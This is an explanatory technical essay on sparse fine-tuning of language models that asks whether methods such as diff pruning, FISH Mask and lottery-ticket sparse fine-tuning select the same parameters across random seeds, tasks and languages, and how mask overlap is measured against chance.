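# Do sparse fine-tuning methods choose the same parameters across random seeds, tasks and languages?

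## Sparse fine-tuning and the question of agreement

Sparse fine-tuning adapts a large neural network to a new task by changing only a small share of its parameters, often less than one percent. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Every sparse method needs a rule for selecting which parameters to change, and researchers have often interpreted the selected parameters as the place where the network stores what it learned for the task. This interpretation raises the question of whether a method selects the same parameters when only its random numbers change, and different parameters when the task or language changes.

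### Difference vectors and masks

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a large body of text with an objective that needs no human labels, such as predicting a hidden word. In fine-tuning, they continue training the resulting parameters on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For classification tasks like these, they also add a new output layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a label. BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that several of the early studies use, has about 340 million parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) added an output layer with 2,048 parameters to it, or 0.0006 percent of the total.

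Ordinary fine-tuning is free to alter all 340 million. Subtracting the pretrained parameters from the fine-tuned ones, position by position, gives a list of differences just as long: the difference vector. Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, made this subtraction the basis of a method. They write

θ_task = θ_pretrained + δ_task

where θ stands for a full list of parameters and δ for the difference vector. They hold θ_pretrained fixed and train δ_task under a penalty on the number of its non-zero entries. A difference vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero. In their main experiments 0.5 percent of the entries may differ from zero, so about 1.7 million parameters of BERT-large change and the other 338 million keep their pretrained values exactly.

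A mask is a list that marks each selected parameter with a one and every other parameter with a zero. For example, a toy network might have six parameters with pretrained values (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, 0.4) and fine-tuned values (0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.0, 0.1). The difference vector is (0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.3), so the mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and the selected set consists of parameters 3 and 6. The mask's density, the selected share of all parameters, is one third. Here, agreement between runs means agreement between their masks. A second run that changed parameters 3 and 6 by different amounts would have the same mask, while one that changed only parameters 1 and 4 would have no selected parameters in common with the first.

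The word "sparse" describes the change to the parameters, not the resulting network. A network with a sparse difference vector still has all its parameters, and nearly all of them are non-zero. Pruning, by contrast, sets the unselected parameters to zero to make the network smaller.

Some methods, including diff pruning and the lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning that Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, set in advance what fraction of the parameters will change. Other methods rank parameters by Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each one. In other cases, researchers find out which parameters changed only after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and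 after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences instead of on answers to copy. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the parameters stayed the same, to within a small numerical tolerance, even though the training did not limit how many could change.

These papers use "sparsity" in opposite senses, which can mislead readers. Ansell and colleagues report a "sparsity" of 4.3 percent for one of their models, meaning that 4.3 percent of the parameters may change. Mukherjee and colleagues define "update sparsity" as the share of parameters left unchanged, so their 96 percent corresponds to a density of 4 percent, nearly the same as in Ansell and colleagues' model.

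### What a seed changes and what it leaves alone

Programs usually get random numbers from a generator that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. In fine-tuning, the seed determines the starting values of the new output layer, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists dropout as a source of randomness, and uses one generator for the output layer and another for data order and dropout. Reinforcement learning often adds sampling noise because many of its algorithms train on text the model has just generated, so a new seed changes the training data as well as their order.

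Changing only the random seed can have a large effect on fine-tuning, even when the pretrained parameters, architecture, task and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, combining up to 25 seeds for the output layer with up to 25 for the data order. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, accuracy had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points across runs, partly because some runs failed to learn the task at all. The output-layer and data-order seeds contributed about equally to the variation. Because results can vary this much, we can't assume that a sparse method will select the same parameters with every seed.

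### Why parameter 5,000 is the same parameter in every run

Comparing masks position by position makes sense only if a position has the same meaning in both networks, which is generally not true of two networks trained from scratch. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing connections does not change the function the network computes. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 such rearrangements for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and point out that only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. A connection at position 5,000 in one network may therefore correspond to one at position 90,000 in another. The two masks would then look unrelated even if the networks had learned the same thing in corresponding places.

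Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model don't start with this problem, since in every run parameter number 5,000 is the same connection between the same two units, with the same initial value. Units could in principle swap roles during training. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues checked for this in BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They applied the matching procedures of Ainsworth and colleagues to the units within each attention head (a component that combines information from different words), and the best match left every unit where it was. The common numbering appears to still hold after fine-tuning, at least in this model and for these components.

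Fine-tuned models whose parameters share a numbering can still reach different solutions. One way to compare two such models is to average their parameters in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture. If the error rises between the two models, a barrier separates them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights generally have no barrier between them, and takes this to mean that pretraining guides them towards the same region. On text classification, Juneja and colleagues found that runs differing only in seed could fall into separate clusters with barriers between them. On a sentence-inference task, one cluster relied on shared words regardless of their order and the other used syntax, although all the models had been trained on the same examples. Whether runs change the same parameters therefore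 has to be measured.

### From saving storage to locating a task

The first reason for sparse fine-tuning was to save storage, rather than to locate the parameters a task depends on. A fully fine-tuned copy of BERT-large takes up 1,297 megabytes, and a developer who serves many tasks needs one copy for each. With diff pruning, the developer keeps one pretrained model plus the positions and values of 1.7 million changes for each task. At four bytes for each position and four for each value, the changes take up 13.6 megabytes per task. Guo and colleagues report that a variant of diff pruning that encourages changes to cluster in the same parts of the network matched full fine-tuning's average score on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks.

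Ansell and colleagues also wanted to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, and interference between several adaptations of the same network. Their other aim was to make adaptations that could be combined by addition. They train one difference vector on plain text in a language such as Wolof and another on labelled English examples of a task such as finding names in text, then add both to the pretrained model. The resulting model performs the task in Wolof without any labelled Wolof examples. Covering every pairing of 4 tasks with 35 languages would take 140 separately trained models, but only 39 difference vectors. According to Ansell and colleagues, changing few parameters helps because two small sets of parameters are less likely to overlap, and so less likely to interfere.

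None of these purposes requires the selected set to be special. A file of 1.7 million changes is equally small whichever parameters it lists, and two difference vectors can have no overlap even if neither marks where a skill is located. The stronger reading, that the selected set reflects something about the model itself, developed gradually. Guo and colleagues expected different tasks to use different linguistic information in the network and therefore to change different parts of it, and they counted the changes layer by layer with this in mind. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, then named the idea skill localization and described their mask as "the location of the skill". For reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable structure that reappears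 in different training runs.

### Four meanings of "the task is localized here"

The localization claim is ambiguous, and evidence for one version of it can leave the others untouched.

The weakest version is that changing the set is enough, or sufficient, for the task. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by grafting. Given a mask γ, they build a model

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pretrained

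where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The grafted model has fine-tuned values inside the selected set and pretrained values everywhere else. In RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, they found sets of fewer than 8,500 parameters, about 0.01 percent of the model, that preserved more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned performance on each of the tasks with larger training sets. This is strong evidence of sufficiency, but it depends on how the model was trained. When they switched from plain stochastic gradient descent to AdamW, a more widely used training algorithm, models trained on a single task no longer contained such small sufficient sets, unless an added penalty kept the parameters close to their pretrained values. Sufficiency also has a second form, in which the experimenter freezes everything outside the set and trains only what is inside. Grafting concerns a finished model;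 restricted training concerns what a model could learn.

A set of parameters may instead be necessary, meaning that performance fails without it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, distinguish necessity from sufficiency for circuits, which are groups of components that together perform an operation. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere in the model is sufficient but not necessary, while one that performs an indispensable step of a longer computation is necessary but not sufficient. For fine-tuning, the obvious test of necessity is to return the selected parameters to their pretrained values and see whether the skill disappears. If it does, the finished model depends on those parameters, but a new run that kept them frozen might still learn the task by changing others.

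The claim can also be that the set is the only one that would work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks compute their answers, tends to assume such uniqueness, and its experiments found several different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested pretrained language models on a series of two-step questions. For each question, he selected 12 neurons whose activity, when overwritten, changed the model's answer, and then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. These experiments altered the activity of neurons, not fine-tuned parameters, so they show only that a sufficient group of neurons need not be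 unique. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ask whether there is one privileged set of parameters or many that work. If two sets with no parameters in common are each enough for learning a task, neither is unique or necessary.

Finally, a set may be specific, meaning that it serves one task and not others. Panigrahi and colleagues measure this by grafting the set found for one task and testing the model on another. They express the gain as a fraction of the gain from full training on all the tasks. In their experiments, the set for one paraphrase dataset helped with a second, but the set for the second did not help with the first. Another of Yavuz's experiments illustrates how easily specificity and importance can be confused. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct answer to questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while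 zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the activity of the same 12 neurons with their activity on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

### Which comparisons bear on the claim

Overlap between masks does not directly test any of the four. The overlap between two tasks or two languages can be called high or low only by comparison with two baselines. One is the seed control, which is the overlap between runs of the same task that differ only in seed. The other is the overlap expected between random sets of equal size. Suppose two tasks share a third of their selected parameters. If two runs of one task share nine tenths, the tasks differ, but if those runs also share a third, the overlap between the tasks doesn't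 show whether they differ.

Besides comparing finished masks, researchers can alter the base model before fine-tuning and check whether the method selects different parameters. This helps separate the influence of the pretrained parameters from that of the task. They can also train on random masks, or on sets that the method passed over. If training succeeds on one of these, the selected set is not the only one that works.

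Agreement also depends on which units are compared. *MechSparse* (2026), which selects whole components of a network for fine-tuning, treats a selection rule as useful only if its scores are reproducible, so it repeats the selection with a second seed and checks agreement against a minimum set in advance. The two runs selected almost the same feed-forward blocks, which are large groups of parameters within each layer, but agreed less on the attention heads near the cut-off. Runs can therefore agree on which parts of a network to change but disagree on the finer choices within them, so agreement on layers or blocks does not show agreement on individual parameters.

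## How each method chooses parameters, and where chance enters

Diff pruning, Fisher masks and lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning all produce a mask of a chosen density, but at different times. A Fisher mask is complete before the first training step, diff pruning forms its mask during training, and lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning takes its mask from a full trial run. Any random event before the mask is complete can influence which parameters the mask includes.

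All three methods use gradients. The loss measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples. Its gradient with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the step.

### Diff pruning: the mask forms during training

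Guo and colleagues penalize the number of non-zero entries in the difference vector, known as its L0 norm, but this number gives training nothing to follow. It stays the same while an entry shrinks from 0.3 to 0.001, then drops by one when the entry reaches zero. They therefore write each entry as a gate times a weight,

δ_i = z_i · w_i

and make the gates random during training. A parameter whose gate is zero keeps its pretrained value. Each gate has a trainable number α_i that controls how likely it is to be open. To set a gate, the program draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes

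s_i = σ(log u_i − log(1 − u_i) + α_i)

z_i = min(1, max(0, s_i · (r − l) + l))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constants l = −1.5 and r = 1.5 stretch that range to run from −1.5 to 1.5, and the last step sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result, called a stretched Hard-Concrete gate, can be exactly zero, as sparsity requires, but between 0 and 1 it varies smoothly with α_i, so training can adjust α_i using its gradient. When α_i is 0, the gate is fully closed (0) in half of all draws, fully open (1) in a sixth and partly open in the rest. Guo and colleagues start every α_i at 5, where a gate closes in only about 0.7 percent of draws. They start every weight at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

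The expected number of open gates has a simple formula, and the training objective adds it to the task loss as a penalty:

average task loss + λ · Σ_i σ(α_i − log(−l/r))

With these constants the logarithm is zero, so each gate's term in the penalty is σ(α_i), its probability of being open. The penalty weight λ is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, but BERT-large has 340 million gates, so the penalty is about 42 at the start of training. An untrained classifier with two labels has a loss of about 0.7. Training therefore pushes gates shut unless keeping them open lowers the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

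After this stage, the program draws the gates one last time and multiplies them by the weights to get a difference vector. The penalty alone does not produce an exact density. In the structured variant described below, it left 0.6 to 3.3 percent of the entries non-zero, depending on the task. Guo and colleagues then keep only the largest 0.5 percent of all entries by absolute value (projection). On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, this removes about 85 percent of the entries that the gates had let through. For such a task, the final mask depends heavily on the size of the changes as well as on which gates stayed open. Finally, they train the surviving entries for three to five more passes through the data with the mask fixed. Leaving out this fixed-mask training lowered the average validation score from 84.9 to 81.4, even without projection.

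The structured variant adds a second gate that a whole group of parameters shares:

δ_i = z_i · z_group · w_i

Each weight matrix and each bias vector (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs) is a group, which makes 393 groups in BERT-large. Closing a group's shared gate leaves the entire group at its pretrained values. At a density of 0.5 percent, structured diff pruning left an average of 28.1 percent of the groups unchanged, compared with 6.3 percent without the shared gates. With the gates, the figure ranged from 12.2 percent on the STS-B task to 64.6 percent on SST-2, which uses film reviews.

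On the GLUE test sets, the structured variant averaged 80.6, the same as full fine-tuning, and the unstructured variant averaged 79.4. Much of the unstructured variant's shortfall came from STS-B and RTE, where it scored about three points below full fine-tuning. Raising the density above 0.5 percent made little difference. On the validation sets, the structured variant averaged 82.5 at a density of 0.1 percent, 84.8 at 0.5 percent and 85.1 at 1 percent, compared with 85.0 for full fine-tuning.

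A new seed can change the mask at several points in this procedure. Every draw of the gates uses fresh noise for hundreds of millions of parameters. If two parameters can do the same job, the noise may lead training to rely on one of them early on, and the penalty then pushes the other's gate towards closing. The last draw of the gates is also random, so a parameter with α_i near zero has about an even chance of being dropped. Guo and colleagues found that a single draw worked as well as alternatives such as averaging several, but they compared performance, which could be equal for different masks. Dropout and the order of the training examples also affect both gates and weights, as do the starting values of the new output layer, which trains alongside the difference vector without any penalty. In the structured variant, a shared gate that closes under one seed and stays open under another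 would make the two masks differ over a whole matrix.

Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each task and used a rate five times higher for SST-2 than for MNLI, a large sentence-inference dataset. The masks for these two tasks could therefore differ partly because of the learning rate.

### FISH Mask: the choice comes before training

In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) choose a mask without learning it. They score every parameter once in the pretrained model, then train only the k highest-scoring ones. They call the result a FISH Mask, for "Fisher-Induced Sparse uncHanging".

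The score measures how much the model's predictions change when a parameter changes. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to label y for input x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predictions move when a small vector δ is added to the parameters:

KL = E_y[log p_θ(y|x) − log p_(θ+δ)(y|x)]

E_y stands for an average over labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Expanding the second logarithm in powers of δ gives a first-order term that averages to zero, because the probabilities must always add up to one. The leading term that remains, averaged over inputs, is

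KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ, with F = E_x E_y[g gᵀ] and g = ∇_θ log p_θ(y|x)

F is the Fisher information matrix. (Sung and colleagues omit the factor ½, which makes no difference to a ranking.) For BERT-large this matrix would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so they compute only the diagonal, which has one entry per parameter. If parameter i alone changes by a small amount ε, the divergence is about ½ ε² F_ii. The diagonal entry is therefore a measure of that parameter's individual effect, and N training examples give an estimate of it:

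F̂_i = (1/N) Σ_n E_y[(∂ log p_θ(y|x_n) / ∂θ_i)²]

This is an average squared gradient. Using only the diagonal ignores how parameters work together, so two parameters with the same effect on the predictions both score highly, whereas diff pruning's penalty discourages changing both.

The formula averages over labels that the model predicts, so it does not use the correct labels in the training set. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, replaces this average with the squared gradient for the correct label. Sung and colleagues tried both versions at a density of 0.5 percent, and both averaged 82.5 on the GLUE validation sets. A mask chosen without the task's labels therefore performed as well as one chosen with them. They used the empirical version in their experiments because it takes less computation.

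With this mask, BERT-large averaged 82.6 on the GLUE test sets, against 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 81.5 for Sung and colleagues' rerun of diff pruning. Guo and colleagues averaged a different mix of scores, so these three averages are comparable only with one another.

Chance can affect a FISH Mask through the output layer and the choice of examples. The new output layer is still untrained when the scoring takes place, and every gradient passes through it. This is easiest to see with two labels. Suppose h is the network's internal representation of the input, v·h is the output layer's score for label 1 over label 0, and p is the resulting probability of label 1. Then

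∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i = (y − p) · (v · ∂h/∂θ_i)

The seed sets v, so it also determines which parts of the representation affect the scores most. If a parameter mainly affects a part that v weights near zero, it will score low under that seed but may score high under another. Sung and colleagues report that the scores are a good guide to importance despite the random layer. They always include the output layer in the mask.

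The choice of examples also affects the mask, because the method normally estimates the scores from a sample of 1,024. The mask does not change once training begins, so two runs with the same scoring examples and the same initial output layer will have the same mask whatever the order of the training data, provided that dropout is off during scoring.

Sung and colleagues tested how many examples are needed to score the parameters by varying the number and measuring the average GLUE validation score over five seeds. With no examples, the mask is random. Performance had already reached its highest level with 32 examples and stayed roughly level as more were added. So 32 examples are enough to find a mask that trains well, but they did not compare the masks themselves. The sampling error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so going from 32 examples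 to 1,024 still reduces the error in each parameter's score by a factor of nearly six. Many parameters probably have scores close to the cut-off, and these can enter or leave the mask as the estimates improve. The level performance is equally compatible with a stable mask and with a changing mask whose parameters are interchangeable.

### Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning: a trial run makes the choice

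Ansell and colleagues' method, LT-SFT, uses ordinary fine-tuning to select parameters. The first phase starts from the pretrained parameters θ⁽⁰⁾ and trains all of them to reach θ⁽¹⁾. The K parameters with the largest absolute change, |θ_i⁽¹⁾ − θ_i⁽⁰⁾|, form the mask. The second phase resets every parameter to its value in θ⁽⁰⁾ and trains again, changing only the K selected ones.

The name comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a neural network contains a smaller network, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network's performance when trained by itself. To find one, researchers train the network and permanently set some parameters to zero, typically those with the smallest final values. They then reset the remaining parameters to their original values and train again, and they can repeat this cycle.

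LT-SFT keeps the rewinding but leaves unselected parameters at their pretrained values instead of setting them to zero. It also ranks parameters by how far they moved rather than by their final size. For example, a parameter that goes from 0.90 to 0.91 would survive pruning by size, but LT-SFT probably wouldn't select it.

How much a parameter changes during training is not a neutral measure of its importance. Ansell and colleagues found this when they trained difference vectors for languages by having the model predict hidden words. The model uses its embedding matrix, which has a row of numbers for every vocabulary entry, both to turn input words into vectors and to score each entry at the output as a candidate for the hidden word. When they left this matrix free to train, it contained the vast majority of the K most-changed parameters, and performance on later tasks suffered. They suspected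 this was because the matrix is close to the model's output. They therefore separated the two uses into two matrices and froze the output one. They also froze the parameters of layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer.

If the output embeddings had stayed trainable, masks for different languages would all have been concentrated in that matrix because of its position in the network. Differences in vocabulary can also make masks less alike. The input embedding of a word that never appears in the training data receives no gradient from the task, so it does not change. Masks for two languages written in different scripts would therefore tend to include different input embeddings, even if both languages used the rest of the network in the same way.

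In LT-SFT, the choice of parameters depends on all the randomness of a full training run. Data order, dropout and the output layer's starting values influence how far each parameter moves, and in language runs so does the choice of words to hide. Ansell and colleagues also save the model at regular intervals and keep the version that does best on held-out data, so small fluctuations in that score can change the point at which they measure movement. Task runs are also affected by chance in an earlier run, because they start from the pretrained model plus a difference vector for English, which was trained with its own seed. Within a single run, the output layer starts the second phase from the same random values that influenced the choice of mask in the first.

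Guo and colleagues had already tested nearly the same selection rule as a baseline. They fully fine-tuned BERT-large, kept the 0.5 percent of parameters that had changed most, and continued training those from their fine-tuned values instead of rewinding them. This averaged 75.5 on the GLUE test sets, about four points below unstructured diff pruning, which selects parameters with learned gates, at the same density. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap rewinding would have closed.

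### The three rules on one set of parameters

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the rules can select different parameters. The model has six parameters, and each method may select two. The gradients come from two training examples, A and B, before training. The last two columns give the results of a full fine-tuning run and of diff pruning's gated training.

| Parameter | Pretrained value | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Average squared gradient | Change in full fine-tuning | Gate × weight |
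|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | −4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 9 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FISH Mask selects parameters 1 and 2, which have the highest average squared gradients. LT-SFT selects 2 and 3, whose values changed most. Diff pruning selects 3 and 4, so it shares none with FISH Mask.

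FISH Mask and LT-SFT rank parameter 1 differently. It strongly affects the predictions on both examples, but A and B push its value in opposite directions, so it ends up almost where it started. FISH Mask squares the gradients, which removes their signs and hides this conflict. The training algorithm can make the two methods' choices differ further. Ansell and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. A parameter with small but consistent gradients can then move as far as one with large gradients, which is how parameter 3 can move slightly further than parameter 2.

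Diff pruning leaves out parameter 2 for another reason. Suppose parameters 2 and 3 can make the same correction to the model's answers. Once parameter 3's gate is reliably open, keeping parameter 2 as well increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. Under another seed, the gate noise might favour parameter 2, and diff pruning would select parameters 2 and 4. Similarly, LT-SFT would replace parameter 2 with parameter 4 if a different data order moved parameter 4 by 0.075 instead of 0.05. In both cases, the task and the pretrained model stay the same.

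### Newer selection scores

Recent work mostly still scores parameters and selects the highest, but looks for scores that are better or take less compute. *Refining Salience-Aware Sparse Fine-Tuning Strategies for Language Models* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared eight scores, most of them from research on pruning, on language models with about 110 million to 7 billion parameters. The scores included the gradient of the loss (g), the Fisher score (g²), the size of the parameter's pretrained value (|θ|), and the product |g · θ|, which estimates the effect of removing the parameter. The study used 1,024 examples to estimate the scores that needed training data.

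The plain gradient was the most reliable. On six GLUE tasks it averaged 88.45 with OPT-350m, a language model from Meta, and 87.42 with BERT-base. The Fisher score was erratic: with BERT-base it averaged 86.91 and gave the best result on three of the six tasks, but with OPT-350m its accuracy on MNLI was only 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma2-2B answered 50.3 percent correctly with the gradient score and 41.5 percent with the Fisher score, under the more lenient of two marking rules.

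The gradient score averages gradients over examples, so opposite signs cancel. The Fisher score squares each gradient before averaging, which prevents this cancellation and can change the ranking. Squaring after averaging would leave the ranking by magnitude unchanged. The gradient score therefore favours parameters whose gradients tend to have the same sign across examples. In the toy model, the average gradients of parameters 1 to 6 are 0, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, so ranking by average gradient selects parameters 2 and 3, as LT-SFT does.

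Selecting parameters by size alone, with the score |θ|, uses neither task data nor random numbers, so outside the new output layer it gives the same mask for every task and every seed. Perfect agreement between tasks under this rule therefore reveals nothing about the tasks. The rule did badly on some GLUE tasks, but it came close to the gradient score when Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B and Qwen2-7B on general instructions and tested them on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, averaging 61.7 against 61.9. All eight selection rules fell within two points of one another on this test, and Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for smaller models.

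They also tested two choices that affect what can be learned from a mask. A method can rank all parameters together, or rank them within each layer and select the same share from every layer. Neither was consistently better with a fixed mask, but selecting equal shares forces every run to have the same distribution of selected parameters across layers. A method can also recompute the mask during training. With all layers ranked together, recomputing it every 1,000 steps raised BERT-base's average from 87.4 to 88.3 and lowered OPT-350m's from 88.5 to 86.1. Because the procedure keeps earlier changes when it switches to a new mask, the final difference vector can include more parameters than any one mask allows. Recomputing also lets data order influence the selection, which cannot happen in the original FISH Mask once scoring is over.

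*GEM* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the pretrained value, but divides the gradient by it. The score, |g/θ|, is meant to find the parameters that will change most in proportion to their starting values. In the toy model, the ratios for parameters 2, 3 and 4 are 5, 2.5 and 10, so this rule selects 2 and 4. Parameter 4 has a high ratio because its pretrained value is only 0.1.

Their theoretical case for the ratio is weak. A small step of plain gradient descent on parameter i lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times g_i², whatever the value of θ_i, which favours ranking by gradient. The experimental case is better. On a word-meaning task with OPT-125m, masks based on the ratio gave the largest estimated drop in loss of the four strategies that Kang and colleagues compared over three seeds. But the estimate multiplies the initial gradient by the total change in the parameters,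 so it may differ from the actual drop. Dividing by θ may also affect agreement between runs, because pretrained values are the same for every seed and task, and parameters very close to zero will therefore tend to have high ratios in all of them.

GEM also varies how many parameters it selects in each layer. It selects more in layers where the ratios are large overall and spread over many parameters, and fewer where a handful of parameters dominate. It measures spread by entropy, which is highest when all the ratios in a layer are equal. With OPT-1.3B and a density of 0.1 percent, this allocation reached 72.4 percent accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 68.3 percent when every layer received the same number.

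Other work has made Fisher scores cheaper. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, point out that Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every parameter in order to scale its steps. They reuse these numbers in place of a separate Fisher calculation, which took about 87 seconds for each GLUE task in their setup. Reading the stored numbers took less than a tenth of a second. Masks from the two scores gave almost the same average on GLUE with BERT-large, 82.4 for the Fisher score and 82.3 for the recycled one. (Their results list a density of 0.5 percent, while their description of the experiment says 50 percent.)

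The recycled score differs from the Fisher score in three ways that matter for agreement. First, Adam averages the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring. If A and B fall in the same batch, parameter 1 of the toy model scores 0 instead of 16, and the selection changes to parameters 2 and 3. Second, Adam's running average includes gradients from earlier steps, when the parameters had other values. Third, and most importantly, the recycled score is available only after a model has been trained. Li and colleagues describe using the mask to return a fine-tuned model's unselected parameters to their pretrained values, whereas Sung and colleagues select parameters before training. The recycled score saves computation, but it makes the mask depend on data order and dropout, which a mask computed before training avoids. The two scores give nearly equal GLUE averages, but this doesn't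 show how many parameters their masks share.

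## How to measure overlap and what chance alone would give

The number of parameters that two runs share depends partly on how many each run selects. Two runs that each select half of a model at random will share about a quarter of the model's parameters, while two that each select 0.5 percent at random will share about 0.0025 percent. To judge agreement, researchers need a measure of overlap that accounts for the sizes of the sets and a baseline for the overlap expected by chance.

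### One-sided overlap and the Jaccard index

Call the selected sets from two runs A and B. Let |A| be the number of parameters in A, A ∩ B the parameters in both sets, and A ∪ B the parameters in at least one. One-sided overlap is the share of one set that also lies in the other:

o_A = |A ∩ B| / |A| and o_B = |A ∩ B| / |B|

The Jaccard index divides by the combined set instead:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

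If each set has four parameters and two are in both, the one-sided overlap is 50 percent. The combined set has six parameters, so the Jaccard index is 1/3.

When both sets have k parameters, the two one-sided overlaps are equal and can be written o. The sets share ok parameters and together contain 2k − ok, which gives

J = o / (2 − o) and o = 2J / (1 + J)

For small overlaps between sets of equal size, the Jaccard index is about half the one-sided overlap, so it is easy to misread. Adewuyi and colleagues say that random masks with a density of 1 percent share less than 0.5 percent of their parameters, based on a Jaccard index of about 0.005, but each mask shares about 1 percent of its parameters with any other. For sets of different sizes, the conversion is 1/J = 1/o_A + 1/o_B − 1, where o_A and o_B are the two one-sided overlaps.

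### What two random sets share

Suppose the model has n parameters, A has density p and B has density q. Hold A fixed and draw B at random. Every parameter in A then has probability q of also being in B, so the expected one-sided overlap o_A is simply q, the density of the other set. The expected number of shared parameters is pqn. Dividing by the expected size of the combined set gives the chance value of the Jaccard index:

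J_chance = pqn / (pn + qn − pqn) = pq / (p + q − pq)

The average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but with millions of parameters the difference is negligible. When both masks have density p, the formula becomes p/(2 − p). *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of pruning, writes the same quantity as (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the share of parameters outside the mask. At s = 95 percent it is about 0.026. Adewuyi and colleagues' random masks match the formula. At a density of 1 percent it gives 0.00503, which is also the average overlap across all pairs of their five masks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

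Chance overlap is very low at the densities that diff pruning uses. Two random sets of 1.7 million parameters from BERT-large's 340 million share 1.7 million × 0.005 = 8,500 parameters on average, with a standard deviation of √(1.7 million × 0.005 × 0.995 × 0.995), or about 92.

Suppose that two real runs share 5 percent of their selected parameters, or 85,000. This is ten times the chance level and more than 800 standard deviations above it, yet 95 percent of each set is absent from the other. With sets this large, even an overlap of 0.52 percent would be more than three standard deviations above chance, so the size of the overlap is more informative than its statistical significance.

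### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), dealt with the same problem in a different setting, where an algorithm chooses which input variables a classifier should use. Her index divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For two sets of equal size, this is

(o − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the chance overlap. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. In her worked example, two sets of three variables out of ten share two, so o = 0.67, c = 0.3 and the index is 0.52. For the BERT-large example, it is (0.05 − 0.005)/0.995, or 0.045.

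The uncorrected Jaccard index rises with the size of the sets, even when the choices are random. If two sets each contain nine of the same ten parameters, they must share at least eight, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.8. Reinforcement learning can produce sets large enough for this to matter. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained from one base model with reinforcement learning. In the layer it reports in detail, the Jaccard index expected by chance ranged from 0.37 to 0.47, depending on the weight matrix. A chance value of 0.43 corresponds to sets that each contain 60 percent of the weights.

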